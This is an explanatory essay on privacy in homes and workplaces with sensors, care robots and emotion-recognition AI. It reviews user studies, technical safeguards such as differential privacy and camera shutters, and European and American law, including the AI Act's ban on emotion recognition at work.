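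The participants' worries stopped growing after about three months. Nearly all the participants had changed their behaviour to control what the system recorded. Some hid what they were doing from the sensors, and others did it somewhere else. The researchers thought this was why the worries levelled off, so this pattern may not mean that people simply get used to cameras.

Oulasvirta said these changes made the home "fragile", because any unexpected social event could disrupt them. For example, someone who has moved all his private conversations to the garden has nowhere private to talk when his sister arrives in tears on a rainy night.

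This is the best evidence here of mental intrusion, because keeping track of what a device can see and hear takes up attention even for someone who successfully hides everything. Participants who hid more went to more trouble, even though the researchers learned less about them.

The participants also lost informational and physical privacy. The researchers were surprised that computer logging disturbed participants as much as filming did. The logs removed the anonymity of their online conversations, while the cameras took away their solitude and recorded nudity and sex.

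The twelve participants were a small and unusual group. They had answered an internet advertisement, and anyone who hated the idea of cameras at home was unlikely to apply. All ten households had the equipment, so the researchers could not compare them with similar households without it. The study was also run by a university team that had made careful ethical and legal preparations, and people might react differently to a landlord or an insurer.

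### Four cameras and a hidden face

The Finnish participants could say what bothered them, but a camera may also affect people in ways they don't notice. Seymour, McNicoll and Koenig-Robert (2024), in *Big brother*, tested this on 54 students. They showed some of the students a live video feed of the booth where they would sit, asked them to sign a form agreeing to be monitored, and left them alone there to do a task with four cameras pointing at them. The others did the same task in the booth without cameras.

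Each student looked through mirrors that showed a different picture to each eye. One eye saw a flickering coloured pattern, which for a few seconds stops people from noticing what the other eye sees. The other eye saw a face that gradually became clearer. The student pressed a key as soon as she could tell whether the face was on the left or the right.

The watched students took 3.02 seconds on average and the others 3.79. To check whether the watched students were just trying harder to please the experimenter, Seymour and colleagues repeated the experiment with another 42 people, using striped patterns instead of faces. This time the cameras made no real difference (3.81 seconds against 3.86), so being watched doesn't seem to make people faster at every task.

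All the watched students knew that someone was monitoring them, but 24 of the 26 described the feeling as mild. They were no more anxious after the task than before it, and none thought the cameras had affected how well they did.

The experimenters didn't learn what the students were thinking, so if this was a loss of psychological privacy, it was mental intrusion. Noticing a face three-quarters of a second sooner seems a minor harm, but Seymour and colleagues suggest the effect may matter for public mental health, because people with psychosis or social anxiety can also be unusually sensitive to other people's gaze. Their experiment doesn't show that cameras cause either condition. It does suggest that questionnaires can miss some effects of being watched, because people may not be aware of them.

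*Gaze direction and face orientation modulate perceptual sensitivity to faces* points out that the flickering-pattern method can't separate how well people see something from how readily they report it, so even this evidence calls for caution. A watched student might press the key on a fainter hint of a face without seeing it any sooner. The striped patterns rule out a general readiness to press, but not one that applies only to faces.

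The watched students had cameras in the booth and a person next door who could see them, while the others had neither. So we don't know whether software would have had the same effect as a human watcher, or whether switched-off cameras would have been enough.

Some of the paper's figures don't match, either. The two group sizes in the abstract are reversed in the method section. The researchers also report excluding people who scored above 39 for general anxiety, yet both groups averaged nearly 48. The result would be more convincing if another laboratory replicated it.

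### Monitoring at work

Researchers have combined many studies of electronic monitoring at work in meta-analyses, which are statistical summaries of earlier results. Ravid, White and colleagues (2020), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers*, found that workers had more positive attitudes when employers monitored them more openly and less invasively. Monitoring without an explicit purpose was not associated with better performance. Siegel, König and Lazar (2022) used 70 samples of workers to study the effects of monitoring on job satisfaction, stress, performance and counterproductive behaviour.

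These are useful for an employer to know, but none of them measures privacy. Suppose a delivery driver becomes less satisfied with her job after her company installs a tracking system. She may dislike the company knowing that she stops at her mother's flat every Wednesday, dislike having a camera pointed at her for eight hours, or be unable to stop thinking about her score. The first complaint is informational, the second physical and the third psychological, but all three would lower her job satisfaction.

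A meta-analysis compares studies that differ in many ways. Employers who explain their monitoring may be better employers in general, so their staff may like them for reasons other than the explanation.

### What people say about robots

Few people have lived with a social robot (one designed to interact with people), so researchers have mostly asked people to imagine one. For *The Robot Privacy Paradox* (2020), Lutz and Tamò-Larrieux surveyed Americans online in 2016 and analysed 480 responses. Respondents saw pictures of robots with people, then rated various worries from 1 (no concern at all) to 5 (very high concern).

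Respondents worried most about manufacturers, for example that a company would sell their data or fail to protect it. These worries scored 3.72 on average, compared with 3.17 for worries about other people using the robot for identity theft, hacking or stalking. (Lutz and Tamò-Larrieux call this second group "social" concerns, but they are not about choosing one's company.) Physical concerns scored only 2.22.

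It would be easy to conclude that people care about their data and don't much mind what a robot does around their bodies. But the five questions about physical privacy asked whether the robot might:

- damage or dirty the respondent's belongings
- ask personal questions
- snoop through belongings such as pictures
- enter places where it shouldn't go, such as a bedroom
- use things it shouldn't, such as pillows

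None of them was about a robot seeing the respondent undressed. A robot that leaves mud on the sofa is a nuisance, but it doesn't invade anyone's privacy. Lutz and Tamò-Larrieux themselves warn that some questions describe more extreme risks than others, so the scores need careful comparison.

The survey had no scale for psychological privacy. The closest question, about being asked personal questions, was counted under physical privacy and got the lowest score of all, 1.90. That is some evidence that people don't expect a robot to pester them, but it doesn't show whether they would mind a robot that worked out their mood without asking.

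Psychological privacy also came up less often than informational or physical privacy when people talked freely in focus groups that Lutz and Tamò-Larrieux describe in a later paper. The groups discussed robots that a person can drive remotely, and the researchers counted 106 mentions of informational concerns, 60 of physical concerns, and 16 each of social and psychological concerns. Only 13 people took part.

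Duke University researchers interviewed 19 Americans in 2024 for *Is it always watching?* All of them owned a smart-home device and had used an AI chatbot. The researchers described a home robot that could recognise faces and voices, map the house and move around it. They did not mention privacy until the last part of the interview, so earlier remarks about it were unprompted.

About half of the participants worried about the robot recording sound and video. Only a few worried about it moving around, although one imagined it digging through her purse to look at her credit cards. A few disliked the idea that it would infer things they hadn't told it.

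Participants raised no new privacy concerns about using the robot for therapy, even though people tell therapists things they tell nobody else. They worried that the robot would give bad advice.

One explanation is that people think of the devices they already know. Most of the 19 participants described social robots by comparing them to products such as Alexa or ChatGPT, which cannot move around. One woman said she wouldn't know where to begin with concerns until she had experienced such a robot.

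Most participants were happy to buy the robot for an elderly relative. One thought it would make a good "watchdog" that could notify him if something happened to his mother. Mrs Pugh's daughter might well feel the same about the unit in her mother's bedroom, but we can't learn what it's like to live with the unit by surveying daughters.

### Who is looking, and who decides

People's reactions also depend on who is operating the machine. *Framing Effects on Privacy Concerns about a Home Telepresence Robot* (Rueben, Bernieri and colleagues, 2017) reports four online experiments that used animated films of a remotely operated robot. In the first, 64 people saw the robot open a fridge, look inside and close it. Those who had read that the operator was their sister were more comfortable than those who had read that she was a home appraiser they had never met in person. Several people called the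 appraiser "nosy".

In the fourth experiment, 65 people imagined giving a party that one guest could attend only through the robot. The guest was either a close friend or a stranger they had met that day. The robot looked at them, opened their desk drawer, picked up a family photograph and went into a messy bedroom with underwear in it. All four measures of concern were higher when the guest was a stranger.

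One of these measures was about how hard it would be to be alone or talk privately while the robot was around. The robot did the same things in both versions, so what its camera recorded can't explain the difference. People seem to find a stranger's presence more intrusive than a friend's, even through a machine.

When Rueben and colleagues asked 65 participants which film was most worrying, 45 chose the desk drawer film. Only two chose the film in which the robot looked at them, and 37 ranked it least worrying.

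Nilgar, Dietrich and Van Laerhoven, in *Privacy Perceptions in Robot-Assisted Well-Being Coaching*, studied whether asking permission helps. They showed 200 people online, mostly from the United Kingdom and the United States, four short videos of a client with a human coach and a robot assistant that had access to the client's activity tracker and calendar. In every video, the robot told the coach that the client had been cycling or jogging on Friday morning, and that a raised heart rate and a calendar entry reading "date night" might indicate "an intimate activity" on Tuesday.

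The videos differed in whether the robot had explained its conclusions to the client beforehand, whether it had asked permission to share them, and whether it spoke up in the session without being asked. Viewers rated from 1 to 7 how appropriately the robot had handled privacy and how much they trusted it.

| Explained its conclusions? | Asked permission? | Spoke without being asked? | Privacy rating | Trust rating |
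|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Yes | 2.77 | 3.96 |
| Yes | No | No | 2.94 | 4.10 |
| No | Yes | No | 4.17 | 4.46 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 4.75 | 4.81 |

Asking the client's permission raised viewers' privacy ratings by about 1.6 points on average. Whenever the robot asked, the client let it share everything, so the coach learned the same facts in all four videos. This supports the control account of privacy, since the ratings changed although the coach's access did not. A defender of the access account could reply that the client lost the same amount of privacy in every video, and that the robot wronged the client only when it didn't ask.

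Nilgar and colleagues found that transparency, meaning the robot's explanation of what it had concluded, had no significant effect. They suggest that telling people about data collection does little good unless they can also refuse it. That is plausible, because knowing that a robot is about to mention your date night is little comfort if you can't stop it.

But the experiment is a weak test of transparency. It used only four of the eight possible combinations, so any two robots that differed in explanation but not in permission also differed in how readily they spoke up. Of the two robots that asked permission, the one that explained itself scored 0.58 points higher for privacy. This difference just missed the usual standard for statistical significance, but the difference in trust between the two robots met it. Nilgar and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't separate the effects of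 explaining and speaking up.

The experiment was also about disclosing information, and its participants were viewers imagining themselves as the client, so it doesn't show whether asking permission would make someone feel less watched.

### Company that records nothing

A robot might reduce privacy just by making people feel they have company. Robot ethicists have mostly treated privacy as a question of who should have which information. One argument in the field is that this leaves out people's need to withdraw from others now and then, which was central to Westin's account of privacy. Companion robots simulate interacting with a person, so if one makes you feel that somebody is there when you want to be left alone, you can't properly withdraw. You then lose privacy even if the robot records nothing.

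Suppose Mrs Pugh's home gives her a small robot that stores and transmits nothing. Every morning when she wakes up, it turns towards her and asks how she slept. She would like to lie quietly for half an hour, but she answers because ignoring it feels rude. The robot interrupts her time alone, even though nobody has found out anything about her or entered her room.

On the access account, she has lost no privacy unless access runs in both directions, as Altman thought. But the robot has occupied her mind, and that is enough for mental intrusion. A rattling radiator might occupy her mind too, but if the argument is right, the robot differs because people feel obliged to be polite to it.

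Some evidence suggests that people could react to robots as company. Seymour and colleagues cite research in which people behaved differently in front of photographs of eyes, and a meta-analysis in which eyes or eye-like images reduced antisocial behaviour by 35 per cent, compared with 16 per cent for cameras. A photograph can't record anyone, but a picture of eyes above a bicycle rack may remind people that passers-by could see them, so this doesn't show that people treat the picture itself as company.

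The robot experiments give the argument less support. Rueben's respondents found it harder to imagine being alone with a robot when a stranger was operating it, but a person operated it in both versions. They were least worried by the film in which the robot looked at them. Nilgar's viewers found a robot slightly more lifelike when it spoke without being asked, but there was no clear sign that they thought worse of how it handled privacy.

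This is only weak evidence against the argument, because everyone was watching a screen. The party films also lasted only about half a minute each, and a robot that is tolerable for that long might be much harder to live with for a year.

The Finnish study lasted long enough, but it doesn't test the argument either. The participants lost their solitude to cameras, which don't imitate people, and they knew the cameras were recording them.

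A better test would compare two robots that store and transmit nothing, with owners who believe this. One robot would chat and look at people, and the other would do the same chores in silence. After a few months, researchers could ask whether owners of the chatty robot were more likely to go into another room to cry or argue with their partners. Studies like this are practical, since in *Investigating Receptiveness to Sensing and Inference*, 22 people in 11 households lived with stand-ins for sensors for four weeks.

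Some owners would probably be glad of the chatty robot. Companionship was the benefit the Duke participants mentioned most often when they imagined buying a robot for themselves. The Duke paper also cites research that found regular contact with a robot seal called Paro could reduce loneliness and improve mood among care home residents. These benefits don't refute the argument, because Altman was right that people want company at some times and not at others. Mrs Pugh might enjoy talking to the robot at four in the afternoon and still want it to leave her alone at seven in the morning.

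She could switch the machine off, which she can't do with a tiresome visitor, as long as she can reach the switch and doesn't feel that she is hurting its feelings.

### Saying one thing and doing another

People often say they worry about privacy and then give their information away, a mismatch researchers call the privacy paradox. Klitgaard and Fessler (2026) note that research on how much people value their privacy online has often produced inconsistent findings.

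Lutz and Tamò-Larrieux found something like the privacy paradox in their first survey. Respondents' privacy concerns had no significant effect on whether they wanted a robot, but the benefits they expected and the opinions of friends and family did.

For *Do Privacy Concerns About Social Robots Affect Use Intentions?* (2021), Lutz and Tamò-Larrieux told 292 people about an imaginary companion robot called MIMO. Half of them read that MIMO complied with privacy law, had protective default settings and stored data securely. The others read that MIMO broke privacy law, was switched on by default, did extra analysis of its users' voices and had worse security. The robot had the same functions in both versions.

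People who read about the invasive robot were less keen to use it, by about two-thirds of a point on a five-point scale. Because the descriptions were randomly assigned, the description caused the difference. The earlier result may therefore mean only that people's general worries about robots poorly predict how they will react to a particular one.

The second study's descriptions drew attention to privacy in a way that advertisements don't, and people who say they would use a robot may not buy one. The two descriptions also differed in several ways at once, so someone who didn't care about voice analysis might have rejected a robot because its manufacturer broke the law. The descriptions were mainly about information, so the result provides very little evidence about physical or psychological privacy.

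Lutz and Tamò-Larrieux cite a meta-analysis of 166 studies, with more than 75,000 participants, which found a small link between privacy concerns and what people do or intend to do. The link didn't seem to hold for social networks. One common explanation for the weak link is that people decide the benefits outweigh the risks.

Another explanation is resignation. One Duke participant called what technology companies know about her "terrifying", but regarded it as part of a "social contract" with them. Someone in this position may use a device for years without ever deciding that it is worth the loss of privacy.

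Surveys that ask mainly about data can't show how much people care about psychological privacy. Lutz, Tamò-Larrieux and Fosch-Villaronga conclude in *How Social Robots Affect Privacy* that research on robots still focuses more on data than on physical, psychological and social privacy. If a questionnaire has four questions about manufacturers and none about feeling observed, manufacturers will appear to be the bigger concern whatever people think. Serenko's survey of patients had a similar problem, because it asked about psychological privacy but used the term mostly to mean having a say in decisions.

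It might help to ask survey respondents whether they would pray, cry or rehearse a difficult phone call in front of the device. But people who have never lived with one would still be guessing. The average age in the two surveys by Lutz and Tamò-Larrieux was about 35, so few of the respondents can have been in Mrs Pugh's position.

Behaviour can mislead too. Most of the Finnish households kept their cameras, so a company that counted only cancellations would have concluded that nine out of ten customers were satisfied, without knowing how many were holding their private conversations elsewhere.

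## Which protections cover which kind of privacy?

The Finnish households that hid from the cameras in their own homes had to protect their own privacy. Engineers and lawmakers can do some of this for people, but most of their measures protect data. Measures that protect the body and the home can be as simple as a lens cover. Measures that protect the mind are rarer, although some would be easy to build.

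### Safeguards for information

A sensing system can process its data inside the device or send it elsewhere. Rueben, Aroyo and colleagues, in *Themes and Research Directions in Privacy-Sensitive Robotics*, describe three arrangements. A Roomba vacuum cleaner did all its processing on board. The toy robot Cozmo relied on a nearby phone or computer, but not on the internet. The talking doll Hello Barbie relied on remote servers, which gave attackers more chances to reach the data. Hackers turned the doll into a device for spying on children.

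Suppose Mrs Pugh's unit analyses its pictures itself and sends out only the word "fall". Anyone who breaks into the company's servers will find no pictures of her. But the camera is still pointing at her, as with the bathroom robot, and if the unit has mood software, it can still play cheerful music whenever she looks gloomy. She would still have to smile at the wall to avoid the music, even though no data about her mood left the room.

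Deleting data limits how long other people can see it. If the home erased Mrs Pugh's log every Sunday, her daughter couldn't read in June what time she had gone to bed in March. But a promise to delete footage may not cover the conclusions that software drew from it, such as mood scores. Deletion also comes too late if a carer has already watched the live video.

Rueben and colleagues suggest that a robot could blur anything it detects as text, in case it sees confidential documents. They want the blurring to happen in the camera's firmware, the software built into the camera, so that the rest of the robot never receives the sharp picture and a hacker can't get it from there. The robot can't blur text it fails to detect. Blurring can also protect the body to some extent, as it did at airports, if it covers the whole figure and not just the face.

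The same researchers suggest levels of clearance, so that a robot discusses family matters only with the family. To do this, the robot has to recognise who is in the room. It would need to know Mr Lacey's face or voice to keep Mrs Pugh's secrets from him, so he would lose some informational privacy to protect hers.

A robot can also give information away by what it does. If it has learned a household's routine and follows it in front of guests, the guests learn the routine too. For example, a robot that brings its owner a whisky at four o'clock every day might do so while a visitor is there. Encrypting its memory wouldn't prevent this. Rueben and colleagues suggest that the robot could return to its factory behaviour around strangers.

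### Hiding one person in a statistic

Differential privacy is a way of publishing results about a group without revealing much about any one member. Suppose a company runs homes with 1,000 residents in total and announces that exactly 137 of them fell in March. Someone who knows whether each of the other 999 fell can work out whether the remaining resident did. The company can prevent this by adding a random number to the count before publishing it.

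The definition compares two sets of records, D and D′, which are identical except that one includes a particular person and the other doesn't. A method M of publishing results is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair, in either order, and every set S of possible results:

Pr[M(D) is in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) is in S]

Pr means probability, e is about 2.718, and ε (epsilon) is a number the company chooses. If ε is 0.5, then e^ε is about 1.65, so no result can be more than 1.65 times as likely with Mrs Pugh's records as without them. Someone who reads the published total therefore learns very little about whether she fell.

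One resident can change the number of people who fell by at most 1, so the company can meet this standard by drawing its random number from a Laplace distribution centered at zero with a scale of 1/ε. The published total will then be off by 2 on average. Choosing an ε of 0.1 lowers the ratio to about 1.11 but raises the average error to 10.

The protection weakens with each release. If the company publishes a total every month with an ε of 0.5, the values add up to 6 over a year, and e^6 is about 403, which is a very weak guarantee. To keep the protection strong over the year, the company has to use a smaller ε for each total and accept less accuracy.

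Differential privacy is no use for the alarm itself, because an alarm has to reveal something about one person. Random noise that hid whether Mrs Pugh had fallen would also hide it from the carers. Differential privacy doesn't stop anybody from applying a general finding to her either. If the totals show that people who get up three times a night often fall, an insurer who knows that she does so can infer that she may be at risk of falling, whether or not the totals included her records.

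Differential privacy in its usual form also lets the company keep the original records, and no form of it removes the sensor from the wall.

### Safeguards for the body and the room

Designers can keep people's bodies out of view by choosing where to put a device. Rueben and colleagues suggest mounting a robot's camera too low to see the tops of tables, where people leave documents. In a bedroom, a sensor near the floor could see somebody lying on the carpet but little more than the ankles of somebody getting dressed. But a robot may need to see higher to do its work, such as picking up a cup.

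A robot can stay out of certain rooms, always or at certain times. Callander, Ramírez-Duque and Foster (2024), in *Navigating the Human-Robot Interaction Landscape*, recommend letting users decide when a robot moves between rooms, so that it doesn't come in while they are changing. They also want robots to keep their cameras off by default and to respect the distances people expect. A receptionist robot, for example, shouldn't come as close as a nurse would.

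Banning a robot from the bathroom does little good if it carries radar, which works through the wall.

A user can see whether a sliding shutter covers a camera's lens, without having to trust the company's software. The shutter doesn't stop a microphone, so the user could undress without being seen but still be overheard on the telephone.

An indicator light shows that a camera is on. It is reliable only if the engineers wire it so that software can't start the camera without turning on the light, and it helps only people who know what it means. It also leaves somebody else to decide whether the camera is on. In the robot coaching experiment, asking permission was what clearly improved the privacy ratings, and an indicator light doesn't give people that choice.

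An off switch gives the person control, and it can protect all three kinds of privacy if "off" stops the sensing and not just the alerts. But using the switch can also create information. If the system records "sensor off, 7 p.m. to 9 p.m.", staff may ask what the person was doing then. Somebody with dementia may not remember how to use the switch, so placing sensors carefully and keeping the robot out of certain rooms may protect them better.

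### Safeguards for the mind

The most effective protection against mental exposure is not to infer mental states. A company can sell a fall detector that outputs only "fall" or "no fall" and includes no mood software. This protection is hard to guarantee if anyone keeps the video, because the home could later have a general AI model score every face in the old recordings for mood. Deletion and on-device processing therefore help here too, though only against exposure.

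Where a system does infer feelings, designers can limit what it does about them. The unit could leave the music to Mrs Pugh, so that it played something cheerful only if she asked for it. A companion robot could:

- stay silent in the morning until somebody speaks to it
- ask a question once and not repeat it
- avoid certain subjects, such as religion or a dead husband, unless the person raises them

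These limits need exceptions. A robot that finds Mrs Pugh on the floor should ask whether she is hurt, and ask again if she doesn't answer.

Callander and colleagues have a separate heading for psychological privacy, but nearly everything under it is about data. They say designers should tell people that the robot records conversations, let them change or delete the records, and store the sensitive ones on the robot. These measures would stop a stranger from reading what Mrs Pugh had said about her marriage, but the robot could still ask her about it every morning.

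Cardiell (2021), in *A Robot Is Watching You*, also complains that writing on robots concentrates on data. He imagines that Danny Kyllo, whose house the agents scanned for heat, buys a humanoid robot called Pandora to help him grow cannabis. Kyllo becomes close to it and tells it his secrets. Cardiell asks, among other things, whether the police could hack Pandora, which good security might prevent. But Pandora can also influence Kyllo's thoughts and feelings, and it could do so just as well without being hacked.

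### Two rights in the European Charter

The European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects private life and personal data separately. Article 7 gives everyone a right to respect for their private and family life, home and communications. Article 8 gives everyone a right to protection of their personal data, which organisations must process fairly, for specified purposes, and with consent or some other basis in law. In 1983, the German census judgment had already given citizens a similar claim over their data.

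Article 8 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights mainly protects informational privacy, while Article 7 also covers the home, even if an intruder collects no data there. Other articles protect the mind without calling it privacy. Article 3 gives a right to physical and mental integrity, and Article 10 protects freedom of thought.

The Charter chiefly binds the EU's institutions, and governments when they apply EU law, so someone with a complaint against a private company would normally rely on more detailed laws. The most important is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which applies to companies as well as governments. It probably covers a live camera in Mrs Pugh's bedroom even if nobody records the picture, because the system still processes images of an identifiable person. The GDPR therefore protects her body indirectly. A carer who watched her through the keyhole would process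 no data, so Mrs Pugh would have to rely on other laws.

Data protection law also covers false conclusions about people, so it avoids the philosophers' dispute about them. A record that Mrs Pugh was miserable on Tuesday is personal data even if she was only squinting into the sun. The GDPR lets people ask for inaccurate data to be corrected, but it is hard to prove how one felt on a particular day.

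### The European ban on inferring emotions

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, deals with mental exposure more directly. Since 2 February 2025 it has banned the use of AI to infer people's emotions at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published two days later, don't bind the courts, but they interpret "workplace" broadly, to include shops, cars, video meetings and job interviews. For example, employers may not track whether call centre staff are angry or supermarket cashiers are happy.

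A university may track students' eyes during an online exam to catch cheating, but it may not use the same software to detect anxiety. Anyone may learn a language at home with an app that infers emotions, but a school that requires its pupils to use that app breaks the ban.

The medical and safety exception is narrow. Treatment must involve an approved medical device, and "safety" means protecting life and health, not preventing theft. Employers may not screen staff for burnout or depression, or monitor their stress in general. They may check for stress in someone who handles dangerous machines or chemicals if there is a specific need, but they may not use the results to judge that person's work. The Commission also wants employers to consider whether something less intrusive would work.

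The ban doesn't mention biometric data, which the AI Act defines as personal data obtained by technical processing of people's bodies or behaviour. The Commission nevertheless limits the ban to inferences from such data, to match the Act's definition of emotion recognition. The ban therefore covers software that infers a worker's anger from the rhythm of her typing, but not from the words she types. The social worker in the American interviews objected to software inferring her feelings from her writing or her body, but the ban would protect her only against inferences from her body.

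There is some justification for the difference, since people choose their words and can reread an email before sending it, but few can control a tremble in their voice. However, workers write to one another all day, and an employer can use a language model to go through years of their messages. A worker who knew this would have to be as careful about what she wrote as Mrs Pugh is about her facial expressions.

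The definition of emotion leaves another gap in the ban. Pain and fatigue don't count as emotions, so an employer may use software that detects drowsy drivers. Detecting a smile doesn't count as recognising emotion either, unless the system infers a feeling from it. The Commission's example is a broadcaster that counts how often its newsreaders smile at the camera. By the same reasoning, a call centre could count smiles and tell its staff to smile more, as long as the software drew no conclusion about their feelings. The ban would protect the staff from mental exposure, because their feelings would stay private, but not from the mental intrusion of having to look cheerful all day.

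The Commission counts recordings of brain waves as biometric data, so the ban on inferring workers' emotions stops an employer from using a headset to find out whether they are bored. It is less clear whether the ban would apply if a headset decoded words that a worker was saying silently to herself, because those words need not reveal an emotion.

### Emotion recognition outside work and school

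Suppose Mrs Pugh's care home is in Ireland. She neither works nor studies there, so the ban doesn't protect her, though it does protect the carer who comes in at night and whose face the same camera can see. The Commission says that care robots are outside the ban even if they sometimes infer the emotions of staff, but that whoever uses them must take steps to avoid screening employees.

The ban was limited to work and education because of the imbalance of power there. That reason seems to apply at least as strongly to a resident, who depends on the staff for her meals, her medicine and her bath. The argument for treating her differently is that emotion recognition may be useful in medicine, for example in detecting depression. This is a good argument when a doctor is treating Mrs Pugh, but a weaker one for a device that runs all day in the hope that somebody will find the scores useful.

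Emotion recognition outside work and education is "high-risk" under the AI Act. Its makers will have to manage risks, document how the system works and make human oversight possible, among other duties. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus, postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. A system already on the market by then has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards, though systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. If a private care home buys Mrs Pugh's unit in 2026 and nobody redesigns it, the duties may never apply to it.

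The Omnibus didn't postpone the duty to tell people when an emotion recognition system is used on them. According to the European Commission's *Article 50* page, anyone who uses such a system professionally must clearly inform the people exposed to it, no later than their first exposure. The Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* adds that this duty has applied since 2 August 2026 and covers software that analyses recordings as well as live video. Fines can reach 15 million euros or 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover.

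Under this rule, the home must tell Mrs Pugh that the unit infers her emotions, but it need not say why. The GDPR requires more. Callander and colleagues explain that organisations must tell people what they will use personal data for and how long they will keep it.

Telling the resident about the unit is better than deceiving her, but it doesn't reduce her exposure, and it may make her start smiling at the unit. She also needs to be able to refuse. If the home relies on her consent, the GDPR requires that she be free to say no, which is hard to ensure when she can't easily move out.

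Only one example in the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) comes close to recognising mental intrusion. A watch that infers its wearer's mood and suggests ways to improve it is high-risk even if only the wearer sees the results. Nobody else learns anything in that case, so there is no mental exposure, but the watch can still keep prompting her about being sad.

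The draft doesn't class language-based AI companions as high-risk in themselves. A companion that infers feelings from a user's voice or video could be high-risk, but it could infer the same feelings from typed messages without falling into that category. A user who types "I can't stop crying" would then have less protection than one whose distress is inferred from their voice.

The AI Act also bans AI that manipulates people or exploits their vulnerability in harmful ways, in any setting. The ban could cover a companion robot that used Mrs Pugh's loneliness to get money out of her. It is unlikely to cover cheerful music, because it requires significant harm.

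Physical privacy hardly affects how the EU AI Act classifies a device. According to the European Commission's *Biometrics* page, thermal cameras that only detect whether somebody is present are not high-risk, because they neither identify people nor rely on biometric data. That reasoning is sensible for the page's examples, which are cameras that find empty seats on trains and people on railway tracks. But a thermal camera that checked whether a care home resident was in the bath could pass the same test, even though a carer who opened the picture would see her naked. The home would still have to comply with the GDPR, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* points out that a system the Act does not ban may still be unlawful under other laws.

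### American laws on faces and brains

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act, passed in 2008, requires private companies to get written consent before collecting a person's fingerprint, voiceprint, or scan of their eye, hand or face. The company must first explain in writing what it is collecting, why, and for how long. People can sue companies that don't comply, which makes the law more effective than one that only officials can enforce.

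The Illinois law protects informational privacy, especially the ability to go about without strangers recognising you. It has no rule about what companies may infer. Mood software may come under the law if it scans the geometry of a face, but the company then needs consent only for the scan, not for the conclusion about the person's feelings. The law's list of biometric identifiers doesn't include the way people walk, so it seems not to cover the Wi-Fi reports used to identify walkers in Karlsruhe. The law also excludes information captured from a patient in a health care setting, and a care home might try to rely on that exclusion.

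Colorado and California added neural data to their privacy laws in 2024, and Montana and Connecticut followed with their own rules in 2025. California defines neural data as information from measuring the activity of a person's central or peripheral nervous system, and excludes anything inferred from non-neural information. A headset that detects sadness from brain waves therefore produces neural data, but a camera that detects it from a face doesn't. Colorado covers neural data only if someone uses it, or intends to use it, to identify people, so data that a company collects only to learn what its customers feel might not be covered.

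These laws protect people from some mental exposure, but only through rules about information. They let people refuse or limit certain uses of a recording, but they weren't written for a device that interrupts someone's thoughts without recording them. *Kyllo* limits police use of unusual sensors on homes, but it doesn't bind a private company that sells a sensor to the people who live there.

### UNESCO's recommendation

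In November 2025, UNESCO's member states adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology, meaning devices that record or alter the activity of the nervous system. According to the UK National Commission for UNESCO (2026), the recommendation includes protections for neural data and for information that could reveal mental states. The second category could be broader than the American definitions, since heartbeats and eye movements can also suggest what someone feels.

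The UNESCO framework also covers more than data. CADE's *UNESCO adopts first global ethical framework for neurotechnology* reports warnings against uses that could undermine people's autonomy and against intrusive monitoring at work and in schools, and a call to ban non-therapeutic neurotechnology for children. On paper, the framework therefore addresses both mental exposure and mental intrusion.

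Inside Privacy's *UNESCO adopts first global framework on neurotechnology ethics* notes that the recommendation is not legally binding, though it is addressed to companies and research organisations as well as governments. A worker therefore couldn't sue an employer just for ignoring it. The recommendation also may not cover a supervisor who uses ordinary software to infer feelings from emails, because no neurotechnology is involved.

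### Does the mind need a right of its own?

In 2017 Marcello Ienca, an ethicist, and Roberto Andorno, a lawyer, proposed four human rights in *Towards new human rights in the age of neuroscience and neurotechnology*:

- cognitive liberty, the freedom to use neurotechnology or to refuse it
- mental privacy, protection against others getting at information in one's brain without permission
- mental integrity, protection against harmful interference with one's brain
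- psychological continuity, protection against changes that would alter who one is

The second is a right against mental exposure, and the last two are rights against an extreme form of mental intrusion.

One argument for a new right to mental privacy is that existing privacy rights were designed for information people have already put into the world, such as letters and records. A person can't choose whether to have brain activity the way she can choose whether to write a letter, and she may not know what it reveals. It is also harder to separate the information in a brain recording from the person producing it than to protect a diary's contents separately from its writer.

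In *Brain Data in Context*, Daniel Susser and Laura Cabrera argue against treating brain data as special. They accept that neurotechnology threatens privacy, but think the threats are, at least for now, the same as those from genetic testing or online tracking. A search history can reveal an illness or a secret love affair, and so can DNA or a phone's location. They recommend asking whether information flows in ways that suit its setting, an idea from the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. For example, a brain scan may properly go from a patient to her neurologist, but not from the neurologist to an advertiser. They also worry that special treatment for brain data could weaken the campaign for better general privacy law.

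Chile has tried the first approach, amending its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity and the information from it. Guido Girardi, a former senator who had championed the amendment, bought a headset made by the American company Emotiv, and in 2023 Chile's Supreme Court ordered the company to delete the brain data it had collected from him. Supporters of new rights can point out that the amendment helped him win. Susser and Cabrera's side can answer that an ordinary data protection law would also offer deletion.

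Susser and Cabrera have the better argument about exposure through cameras and text. If the right covers only information from the brain, it doesn't protect Mrs Pugh, who has no electrodes in her head, or the worker whose employer analyses her emails. Ienca has since moved some way towards this view. With Patrick Magee and Nita Farahany, he proposed in 2024 extending protection to other biometric data that can be used to infer mental states. That would cover data from Mrs Pugh's face, but not the worker's emails.

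Existing rights, however, protect poorly against mental intrusion. Rules about how information flows hardly apply to a robot that talks constantly but stores nothing. The Charter's right to mental integrity may help in serious cases, but lawyers would have to argue that cheering someone up against their will harms that person's integrity, and a court might not take the argument seriously. Freedom of thought is more likely to apply where a device tries to change what somebody believes.

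A new right to mental privacy wouldn't solve this unless it covered intrusion, which most of the neural data laws don't. A narrower rule might do more good. For example, lawmakers could require that people be able to silence any device that talks to them or responds to their moods, without losing its other functions. Mrs Pugh could then turn off the music and keep the fall alarm.

### Three designs for Mrs Pugh's room

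Suppose the home offers Mrs Pugh three replacements for the unit on her wall, all meant to help staff reach her quickly after a fall.

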